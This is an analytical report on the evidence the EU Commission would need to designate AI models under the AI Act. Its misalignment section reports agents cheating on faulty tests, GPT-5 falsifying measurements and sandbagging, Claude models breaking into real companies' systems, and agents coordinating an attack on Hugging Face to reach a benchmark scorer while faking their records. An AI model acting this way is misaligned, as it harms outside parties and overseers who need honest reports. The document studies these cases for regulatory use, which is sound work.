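CAISI and UK AISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone tells it to and gives it initial access. This conclusion is appropriately cautious because the simulated network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders deliberately left a path through it.

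If the Commission wanted to designate a model with results like these, the provider would cite the same evaluation, in which two governments found the model far below the leading models. The Commission would therefore have to rely on recital 111 and compare the model with the weaker models above the compute threshold.

The same difficulty would arise with other open models. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the court required a model to match the most advanced ones, the Commission could struggle to designate an open model for its hacking skills, even if that model could attack real companies and anyone could remove its safeguards.

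### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the best-designed biology study. It is a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent up to eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Of these, 76 worked with the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters.

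The tasks together modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus of a type not known to cause disease. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent).

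This is strong evidence by the standards of the field, for reasons a judge can check without knowing any biology. Random assignment makes the two groups similar, so a large difference between them would probably be due to the AI. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The researchers also registered their main measure of success before the trial, so they could not choose a more flattering one later.

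Earlier trials were much smaller. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) summarises one run by Anthropic, in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Such a trial does not test whether anyone could carry out the plan.

Still, Hong's team did not prove that the models were useless, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 percent in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.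 A modest benefit is therefore likely, and a very large one unlikely, for these people using these models.

The models that Hong and colleagues tested are now old. Participants began with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 became available only two weeks before the study ended. The models often proposed the wrong DNA sequences and materials, a weakness that newer models may not share. Participants also may not have used the models as effectively as they could have, since 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable for estimating the worst case.

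The Commission could not base a designation on a trial like this alone. A designation concerns a single model, but participants could switch between three companies' models, so the trial does not show how much any one of them helped. A provider could still cite the trial as evidence that high scores on biology tests do not translate into success in a laboratory. The Commission would have to answer that argument in its decision. It could, for example, test the new model on the DNA assembly problems that the 2025 models failed to solve.

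### One company's biology thresholds

Companies publish more recent evidence in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, Anthropic treats the model as having "CB-1" capabilities, which relate to making known chemical or biological weapons, but not "CB-2" capabilities, which relate to new ones. The company reasoned that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the CB-2 threshold.

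The CB-1 judgment means treating a model as a significant help to people with only basic technical training. This does not necessarily contradict the laboratory trial, because Opus 5.5 is more than a year newer than most of the models in the trial, and treating a model as dangerous as a precaution requires less proof than finding that it is dangerous. The provider would make the second point if the Commission quoted the judgment as an admission, so the Commission would do better to request the test results behind the judgment.

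Anthropic reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. According to passages quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company tested the model in two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare earths. Each had 16 participants, and 13 in the first and 14 in the second thought they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overstate how new its ideas were.

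Mowshowitz, a writer who regularly reviews these system cards, agrees with the decision but wants to know what score would have crossed the threshold, as would a court. If the Commission adopted a company's verdict without a stated criterion, a provider could cite *Artegodan* to argue that the decision lacked a comprehensible link between findings and conclusion. Companies can also change their criteria. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes to its safety policy.

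### Does the test measure the threat?

Researchers call a test valid if it measures what it claims to measure. Biology quizzes are the clearest example of a test of dangerous capabilities that may not be valid. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that models approach perfect scores on most public multiple-choice benchmarks and clearly exceed human experts. Anthropic reports that Claude has outscored experts even on virology questions chosen to match each scientist's speciality, but accepts that a quiz is not enough to establish the risk. Hong's team chose its models partly for their scores on such benchmarks, yet the beginners who used them rarely finished the core tasks.

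A provider's best objection here is that the evidence cannot support the Commission's conclusion, which is one of the things the EU courts check. Even a perfectly accurate score can fail that check, so repeating the tests or scoring them more carefully would not help the Commission.

The Commission could divide its decision into a finding about what the model can do and a prediction of harm. Annex XIII lists benchmarks of capabilities as a criterion, so a test score is direct evidence for the finding. The prediction needs further evidence. If the score comes from a hacking test, the Commission could show how many European companies have networks as weakly defended as the simulated one, or point to the models that broke into real systems in 2026. For a biology quiz, it would need evidence from practical work.

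A benchmark that nearly every leading model passes may be too easy to tell models apart. If a small model and the most advanced one both score 97 percent, the Commission would still need harder tasks to show that they were equivalent.

### Leaked answers and shortcuts

A model may have seen test questions or their solutions during training, which researchers call contamination. This is most likely with public benchmarks. The flaws in ExploitBench date from after 2023, and a model trained in 2026 could have read about some of them. Contamination might help to explain a high score, but it would not explain Kimi K3's failure to take full control in any of the 41 cases.

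A model can also cheat on a test, for instance by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the testing software. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* warns that cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. The institute therefore reviews the logs by hand before it publishes capability results.

The provider would argue that the evidence was inaccurate or unreliable. The coal tar pitch ruling would support that argument if the Commission had known of the problem and ignored it. The Commission could best respond by testing the model on unpublished tasks, discarding any attempt that involved cheating and recalculating the score. If the model does about as well on new tasks as on published ones, contamination probably made little difference.

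How much contamination matters also depends on the danger. A model that has memorised the solution to one hacking exercise may be unable to exploit a different flaw. But a model that has memorised a correct procedure for growing a pathogen can give it to a user, and the procedure is just as useful to an attacker wherever the model learned it. The Commission could therefore argue that memorised knowledge counts in some biology tests, as long as it does not present that knowledge as evidence of reasoning.

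### How hard did the testers try?

Evaluators sometimes use weak elicitation on purpose. For one set of tasks, UK AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens each so that it can compare results over time. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that the results therefore understate what the models can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with the limit, but solved the sixth every time only without it.

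In biology, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticises an RNA design task in which Anthropic allowed the model one million tokens, worth about $50. The reviewers estimate that the human participants had 2 to 10 times more resources. The reviewers suspect the model could have done better, though they agree it probably did not reach CB-2.

A provider's main complaint would be unequal treatment. If the Commission gave the model 100 million tokens and compared its score with older scores that other models had achieved with 2.5 million, the comparison would be unreliable. The provider could also call the evidence incomplete if the Commission had never tested the most advanced models with the same tools. The Commission could fully answer these objections only by testing all the models under the same conditions.

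The provider might also object that no ordinary user would make so much effort. The Commission could reply that the tokens are cheap. UK AISI calculates that a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A criminal could easily afford that, although expert instructions and specially built tools might be harder to get.

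The Commission would also have to choose which version to test when a model is offered with more than one set of safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that these are one model with different safeguards, and that only approved organisations can use Mythos for cybersecurity and biomedical research. Anthropic might argue that a test of Mythos shows nothing about what the public can do with Fable. But the Commission does not remove a model from the systemic risk category because of mitigations, so it would want to test the less restricted version. It should state which version produced each result.

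### Few tasks and few experts

Hard tests are expensive to build, so there are few of them. UK AISI has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and few measurements of how long people take on them. Its comparison of open and closed models used 70 tasks, only 8 of them at expert level. Solving one more or one fewer of those 8 could change a model's score at that level by 12.5 percentage points. For biology and chemistry, human experts are scarce. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 found that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the main evaluations, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

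A small sample makes it easy to mistake chance for a difference, or to miss a real one. In UK AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 percent and Claude Mythos Preview 68.6 percent, a gap within the margin of error according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Such a result would not prove to the Commission that the two models are equivalent, because with few enough tasks, even quite different models can have overlapping margins.

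The provider would argue that the evidence is unreliable, and then that it could not support a finding of equivalence. How much these arguments weakened the Commission's case would depend on what it was trying to prove. One complete attack in ten attempts is enough to establish that Kimi K3 can carry one out, provided the logs show no cheating, but it is weak evidence of how often the model would succeed. A small sample can also be enough to establish a very large gap. Chance could not plausibly explain the difference between 0 and 20 full exploits in 41 cases.

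When the Commission uses expert graders, it should have several of them score the same work separately, and it should record their disagreements. If three chemists all found a plan workable, that would be stronger evidence than an average score from one enthusiast and two sceptics.

### When results disagree

A result is more convincing if a second laboratory can repeat it, but outsiders don't always get the chance. Martino Lena reports that Anthropic did not give UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. Reviewers of the model's biology evaluation also found no sign that any third party had assessed its biological risks before release, although outside testers had examined other risks, such as autonomy.

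Independent evaluators have found similar rates of improvement. In February 2026 UK AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Results from METR, a research non-profit, implied a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks. This agreement makes it less likely that either trend results from one evaluator's methods, but it does not confirm any single model's score.

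Individual scores vary much more, even within one laboratory. UK AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable on short hacking tasks to a leading model released five months earlier. In The Last Ones, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even then. Prompt wording can also affect scores. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which minor rewording made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5 to 20 percent. Two laboratories could therefore report different scores for the same model only because one received more refusals.

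Evaluators can also get different results because they test different versions of a model. UK AISI received a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, which became the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated networks. An evaluator with the older version would have correctly reported that it could not complete both. Evaluation awareness could also make results differ if the model recognized that it was being tested at one laboratory but not at another.

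If evaluations conflicted, a provider would argue that the evidence was inconsistent. If the Commission had cited only the most alarming result, the provider would add that the evidence was incomplete, and the titanium dioxide ruling suggests that this could be enough for annulment. The Commission would need to show that it knew about the lower scores and had a good explanation for them, such as an older version of the model, a smaller token limit or more refusals, but it would not need every laboratory to agree. It could test its explanation by repeating the weaker evaluation with only that factor changed. If the score then rose to match the other laboratory's, the disagreement would support the Commission's case. A provider that had refused outside testing of its model would also be in a weaker position to object that nobody had repeated the result.

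## How strong is the evidence of misalignment?

There is good evidence that some models break rules, and occasionally attack outsiders' computers, to complete the tasks people give them, but little evidence that any current model pursues harmful goals of its own. To designate a model, the Commission would have to show what the model did, how often and under what conditions, but would not have to prove that it had such goals. It could draw on staged tests, observations during training or ordinary use, and real incidents.

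### Staged tests

In a propensity test, researchers give a model a task and an opportunity to misbehave, then count how often it misbehaves without being told to. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 such experiments with about 20,000 agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task with little supervision. The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the automatic tests of their code was faulty, so that only a forbidden cheat could pass it. An agent could obey the rules by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault.

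OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7 percent of the time when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each other's work. After seeing in the record that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94 percent of agents cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid registered the experiments in advance and often changed only one detail at a time, so they are strong evidence that seeing the accepted cheat caused agents to cheat. But they also show that a model's behaviour can depend heavily on its instructions. Some agents cheated before they had seen anyone else do it, and Vaid traced this to a sentence stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Single agents who received that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68. A provider could fairly ask which figure describes its model,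 so the Commission would have to report both and explain which conditions customers are likely to create.

Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. That helps the Commission, because the provider of another model could not claim that every model would have cheated. But the cheating rate of GPT-4.1, a much older and weaker model, rose from 9 percent to 86 percent after a single accepted cheat, so the Commission would struggle to present this kind of cheating as a risk specific to the most advanced models. Vaid also cites another team's finding that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the set-up. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

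Other tests look for scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that a model's developers or users do not want. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes tests of GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. GPT-5 submitted falsified measurements to auditors, broke explicit promises not to use forbidden tools, and underperformed in evaluations to avoid losing capabilities. It did these things less often than o3, an earlier OpenAI model.

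Apollo Research also found that the goals in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, significantly influenced deception. If testers tell a model that nothing matters except one goal, its provider will argue that the model was only following its instructions. The Commission would therefore also need results from tests with ordinary instructions.

### Observations during training

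Observation is less artificial, because nobody designs the situation to provoke misbehaviour. Anthropic reports that in about one in 4,000 of Claude Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour by stating that the website or application was simulated. In one case it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card. The websites really were simulated, so nobody lost money.

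Anthropic also looked for milder cases, in which a model recognised a constraint and then argued its way around it. Late in training, an AI classifier flagged this in 2.0 percent of episodes for Mythos 5 and 2.5 percent for its successor, Mythos 5.1, yet Mythos 5 behaved far worse than Mythos 5.1 in later tests. The training tasks differed between models, so the figures are hard to compare, but a provider could not prove much by pointing to a low rate of misbehaviour in training.

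### The break-ins of 2026

Anthropic found the three break-ins it disclosed in July 2026 by reviewing 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. It later found a fourth, and in September it published an assessment of what had gone wrong.

In each incident, testers had asked the model to find a secret on a fictional target's computers and told it that it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it connected. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model then entered a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's, downloading user data and deleting records. An unreleased research model broke into an outside system but stopped after it recognised a real company's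 name.

The first three incidents involved six runs, about one in 23,500 of those Anthropic reviewed. That figure is a poor measure of the models' tendencies, because most of the other runs presumably did not combine an open internet connection with a task the model could not finish. When Anthropic simulated those conditions, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs. Two newer models did so less often, Claude Opus 5 in 31 percent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent. These rates are probably higher than they would be under normal conditions, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke misbehaviour.

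Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in a biased way to justify carrying on, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has asked the model to conduct a cyberattack.

The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was much larger. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 exchanged messages on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR analyzed 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and 97 of them said one reason was to get access to the benchmark's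 scorer or information about it.

Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. METR describes one agent that refused to take part, but none tried to alert a person. In at least 7 percent of the transcripts, agents faked records of their own actions, although the experiments were small. METR found that the agents were mainly trying to fool the automatic scorer and rarely wrote about evading detection by humans.

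METR's investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and far more text than they could read. They delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them. They did not have time to check the classification of motives carefully. OpenAI set the investigation's scope, which excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a broader pattern. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. The Commission could still use the report, but it should obtain the transcripts and check any findings it relies on.

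The Commission would also have to check which model each finding concerned. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. According to METR, about 95 percent of the agents involved ran on this prototype and about 5 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. The Commission probably could not designate the prototype, because the AI Act does not treat pure research models as general-purpose AI models. To designate GPT-5.6 Sol, it would need to show what that model's agents did.

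### Anecdotes, missing controls and contrived scenarios

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), the best-known criticism of scheming research, is by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at UK AISI, so a provider could quote government scientists against the Commission. The paper compares the field with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. When a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, her trainers took this as evidence of real language, but they had not worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace analysed recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that his trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

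Summerfield and colleagues think scheming research relies too much on striking stories. One widely repeated example is that GPT-4 deceived a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit into solving a CAPTCHA. But a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had done the browsing for the model.

Critics also object to missing controls. In one experiment, models gave wrong answers to dangerous questions because researchers had instructed them to. This is evidence that models follow instructions, not that they hide their abilities on their own initiative. In another experiment, a model blackmailed a fictional employee, but the scenario had put it under strong pressure and closed off other ways of reaching its goal.

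Summerfield and colleagues suggest that the scenario used to frame an experiment can make an ordinary result look sinister. If researchers tell a model to recommend one dessert and then tell it that another is better, it may waver between the two. Summerfield and colleagues regard this as formally equivalent to a model wavering between finishing its task and shutting down, though only the shutdown case sounds like a threat to humanity.

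These objections are persuasive against single transcripts and tests that pressure a model towards one goal. They are much weaker against Vaid's experiments, which had control groups and reported every rate. The break-ins also show that the conditions critics call contrived can arise by accident. OpenAI used a benchmark whose developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, and nobody had made those tasks impossible in order to test whether the agents would cheat.

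Even a contrived test can prove that a behaviour is possible, but not how often it will occur in ordinary use. Summerfield and colleagues want better experiments because they take the risk of scheming seriously, and they do not claim that future models are unlikely to scheme.

### Can a model intend anything?

Summerfield and colleagues also object to describing models as if they had beliefs and desires. They compare a model to an actor, whose willingness to play a gangster is little evidence of how he behaves offstage. METR (2025) used such a description when it attributed cheating in its tests to misalignment because the systems were "aware" that users did not want it and cheated anyway. On the critics' view, the evidence shows only that the models wrote text acknowledging the rule against cheating and then broke it.

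Anthropic ran into this problem with its own incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to have attacked real targets believing they were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation and accepted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on Claude's own statements. If the Commission had closed a case in August based on the July explanation, it would have relied on an account that Anthropic withdrew the following month.

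The case for intentional language is that it can help predict behaviour. Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company but treated the attack as authorised. If that description is right, the model should change its behaviour when told that access is not permitted, but not when given more evidence that the company is real. Anthropic tested this by replaying edited versions of the transcript. The model acted against the company's site in about 69 percent of replays of the original, and in 67 percent when Anthropic added evidence that the company was real. The rate fell to 23 percent when Anthropic added a notice that access was not permitted, and to zero when it added a direct prohibition from the operator.

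The Commission could report all those figures without using the word "believed". The AI Act defines systemic risk by a model's capabilities and effects, so the Commission does not have to prove the model's intent. A decision stating that a model "wanted" to escape would invite an unnecessary philosophical dispute.

### Evaluation awareness

If a model can recognise a test, a clean result is weaker evidence that it is aligned, and a provider can dismiss bad behaviour as the model playing along with an obvious fiction.

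Anthropic's measurements give the provider some support. In the simulated version of the break-ins, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions only in runs where it stated that something was fake. In 76 percent of those runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24 percent, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but dismissed those it encountered as bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved only after correctly stating that the environment was a simulation.

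However, Mythos 5 had written the same thing on the real internet. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident, without the rest of the transcript, and the copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised only about 1 percent as real. Anthropic suggests that training in many simulated environments may bias its models towards concluding that they are in one. The Commission could argue that such a model is dangerous because it mistakes the real world for a test and then treats the test as permission to do harm.

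It is also uncertain whether the stated belief caused the behaviour. Anthropic replayed the point just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the malicious package, adding signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that the internet might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent, but it still acted outside its limits about 45 percent of the time. It abandoned the original route only when Anthropic edited the transcript to state outright that the system was live on the public internet.

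The research model reacted differently. It stopped in every replay when Anthropic added to its reasoning a statement that the target was real, and in none when the statement described a simulation. A provider that blames evaluation awareness would therefore need evidence about its own model.

Such evidence is hard to collect. OpenAI found that after extensive training on difficult tasks, one model's reasoning about tests and rewards became so elaborate that researchers could not easily tell whether it thought it was being evaluated. A model can also recognise a safety test but misjudge what the test rewards, for example by concluding that it should follow every instruction. Summerfield and colleagues add that a model may be able to tell tests from real conversations in other people's transcripts without recognising whether it is being tested itself.

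Some researchers try to suppress evaluation awareness by altering a model's internal activity as it runs, which they call steering. According to *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news report by Smith, UK AISI found that steering a model towards unrelated ideas, such as where to put books, changed its rate of blackmail just as much as suppressing evaluation awareness did. If that is correct, a change in behaviour after steering does not prove that evaluation awareness caused the original result.

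### Is an incident better evidence than a test?

After a real incident, the Commission need not argue that the behaviour could occur outside a laboratory, and a provider would find it hard to dispute facts it had published itself. But an incident has no control group, and outsiders cannot easily repeat it. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's caution that its three incidents were not part of a controlled comparison. The provider also usually holds the records, so the Commission would have to request them.

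The 2026 break-ins also happened while companies or their partners were testing models' hacking skills with the usual cyber safeguards off, so they are weak evidence of how a model behaves on ordinary tasks, such as tidying a customer's database. Anthropic later ran simulated software and data tasks that a model could not complete without probing or crossing a boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59 percent of runs, and Mythos 5.1 in none.

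An incident followed by controlled replays would be stronger evidence than either alone. The incident shows that the behaviour can do real damage, and the replays help explain what triggered it. Both exist for Mythos 5, which makes it the best-documented case so far, though Anthropic was investigating its own product. Anthropic has also given METR access for an independent investigation. The Decoder reports that METR wants such investigations to cover how training and deployment conditions produced the behaviour. The Commission would need that information to answer the provider's most likely defence.

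### A fault in the model or in its deployment?

A provider would probably argue that its engineers, not the model, were at fault. The security company Sophos takes a similar view in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* (McKerchar), which treats the break-ins mainly as failures of containment. Anthropic agrees that properly isolating the test environments would have prevented its incidents. Its testers had not specified which systems were off limits. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon the task, but the exit command did not work. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were hacking Hugging Face.

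Deployment mistakes cannot explain all of the harmful behavior. In Anthropic's simulated break-ins, the share of runs with a severely harmful action ranged from 12 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 to 82 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic warns against relying on the exact ranking because the automated auditor affects the results, but a gap that large suggests that the models themselves differ.

Training partly explains this. When Anthropic trained the final version of Mythos 5, it omitted some exercises that teach a model to accept failure, partly because staff found that version more usable. It now considers the omission a mistake. A version trained with more of these exercises averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale of 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

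In an incident at UK AISI, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) states that the testers had deliberately given it internet access, so misconfiguration was not the cause.

The Commission therefore has a reasonable case that these incidents revealed a property of Mythos 5 that caused damage because containment was poor. Customers can make the same kind of mistake as testers, so the risk remains even if the incidents involved a deployment mistake, although the Commission would need evidence of how common such mistakes are.

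The Commission would find it harder to connect the tendency to high-impact capabilities. In the tests with software and data tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model, tried to cross the boundary in 70 percent of runs, more often than Mythos 5. A provider would cite that result to argue that recklessness is not specific to the most advanced models. The Commission would then need capability tests of both models to show that Mythos 5 could do more damage.

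## What would a designation file that could hold up contain?

A designation file that could hold up would contain test results precise enough to support the Commission's conclusions and an answer to every serious objection the Commission knew about. The case below shows how far a plausible file can fall short of this and what it would take to repair it. Its models, provider and test results are invented, but the formulas and legal rules are real.

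Larch is a general-purpose AI model whose weights anyone can download. Its provider trained it with 6 x 10^24 operations, 60 percent of the compute threshold, so it has no systemic risk status unless the Commission designates it. The AI Office downloads Larch and runs two tests. In the capability test, Larch solves 41 of 60 hacking tasks, and Alder, a model that already has systemic risk status, solves 43. In the propensity test, Larch does programming jobs on a network where it could reach computers it has no permission to use. Another AI model grades 200 runs and flags 12 in which Larch seems to have tried to break into one of those computers.

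The Commission designates Larch, writing in the decision that Larch's capabilities are equivalent to Alder's and that Larch attempts unauthorised intrusions 6 percent of the time. The Commission's file also contains a university study in which Larch solved only 26 of the 60 tasks, but the decision does not mention the study. The provider sues.

### Are 41 and 43 out of 60 equivalent?

Larch solved 68.3 percent of the tasks and Alder 71.7 percent, a gap of 3.3 percentage points. The 60 tasks are only a sample of those the AI Office could have set, and another sample would have produced a different gap. For two independent samples, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give the usual formula for the standard error (SE), which measures how much the gap would vary from sample to sample:

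SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of tasks. For Larch and Alder:

SE = √( 0.683 × 0.317/60 + 0.717 × 0.283/60 ) ≈ 0.084, or 8.4 points

95% interval = −3.3 ± 1.96 × 8.4 ≈ −20 to +13 points

Larch could therefore be 20 points worse than Alder or 13 points better. If the Commission counts models within 10 points of each other as equivalent, these results do not show equivalence. They also do not show a difference, because the interval includes zero. The Commission might wrongly treat the lack of a demonstrated difference as proof of equivalence, an inference that *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) expressly rules out in its own comparisons.

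The Commission's job is slightly easier than this suggests, because only the lower end of the interval matters. It would not help the provider if Larch were better than Alder. Researchers also often test for equivalence with a 90 percent interval, as *Descriptive versus Regulatory Uncertainty in Bounded Predictive Systems* (2026) does. With that interval, the lower end for Larch would be −17, still well below −10.

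More tasks would narrow the interval. If both success rates stayed the same, the lower end would reach −10 at roughly 360 tasks per model:

n ≈ (0.683 × 0.317 + 0.717 × 0.283) × (1.96 / (0.100 − 0.033))² ≈ 360

But the rates would not be exactly the same in a new sample. Even if the true gap were 3.3 points, the Commission would have only about an even chance of showing equivalence with 360 tasks. It would need about 740 hacking tasks for an 80 percent chance, and building that many would take a lot of work.

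The AI Office can make do with fewer tasks if it compares Larch and Alder task by task, since both attempted the same ones. Suppose their results differed on only eight tasks, with Larch alone solving three and Alder alone solving five. The other 52 tasks contribute nothing to the gap, and the interval shrinks to about −13 to +6. With this method, the Commission would need about 115 tasks if the same pattern recurred, or 235 for an 80 percent chance of success.

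Bowyer and colleagues warn that the usual formula understates uncertainty in small tests. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95 percent of the time did so only 92.5 percent of the time. This hardly matters for Larch, because a method better suited to small samples gives −19 to +13. It would matter if a model solved none or all of the tasks, because the formula would then show no uncertainty. Related tasks are another problem, because 60 variations on 12 simulated networks would provide less information than 60 unrelated tasks.

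The 10-point margin could decide the case. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, also uses 10 points, to match the width of its difficulty bands. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* uses 2 points. If the true gap between Larch and Alder were 3.3 points, no number of tasks could show that they were equivalent under a 2-point margin. The Commission would therefore have to explain why 10 points was the right margin for hacking skills, and its explanation would be much more convincing if it had chosen the margin before seeing the scores.

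### How many of the 12 flagged runs were real?

The grader flagged 12 of 200 runs, or 6 percent. For a single rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, among others:

( p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

With p = 0.06, n = 200 and z = 1.96, it runs from 3.5 to 10.2 percent. But this calculation assumes that the grader never makes a mistake. Suppose the AI Office had people check the grader's work, and they found that it flags 3 percent of harmless runs and catches 90 percent of harmful ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that epidemiologists have used for imperfect medical tests since the 1970s:

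true rate ≈ (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

= (0.06 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) ≈ 0.034, or 3.4 percent

At that rate, about 7 of the 200 runs were harmful, and the grader caught 6 of them. It also wrongly flagged about 6 of the 193 harmless runs. So around half of the 12 flags were probably false alarms.

The corrected figure is also less certain than the original. If the grader's error rates were known exactly, the interval would run from 0.5 to 8.3 percent, but the AI Office only has estimates of them. If those estimates came from 100 harmless and 50 harmful runs, the method Lee and colleagues use gives an interval from zero to about 9 percent. Because that interval includes zero, the Commission could not rule out that all 12 flags were false alarms.

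Ignoring the grader's errors makes the evidence look stronger than it is, just as ignoring the clumping of titanium dioxide particles did. This grader overstates the rate of misbehaviour whenever the true rate is below about 23 percent, so its errors count against the provider when misbehaviour is rare. The judges could object because nothing in the decision shows that the Commission considered false alarms. They would not have to decide that 3.4 percent was the right figure. If the file contained the AI Office's own check of the grader, the omission would be as hard to defend as the solubility figure was in the coal tar pitch case.

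### What each side would argue

The provider would argue first that 60 tasks cannot support a finding of equivalence. The Commission's best reply is that, under the standard in *CK Telecoms*, it only has to show that its finding is more likely than not to be correct, and does not need 95 percent certainty. If every size of gap between Larch and Alder was equally plausible before the test, there is about a 79 percent chance that Larch is no more than 10 points worse.

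This is a serious argument, and a court might accept it. But the decision mentioned neither a margin nor a probability, and the Marketplace ruling prevents the Commission's lawyers from adding that reasoning in court. The AI Office could also have removed much of the doubt by running more tasks on a model it had already downloaded, and a court would probably ask why it had not.

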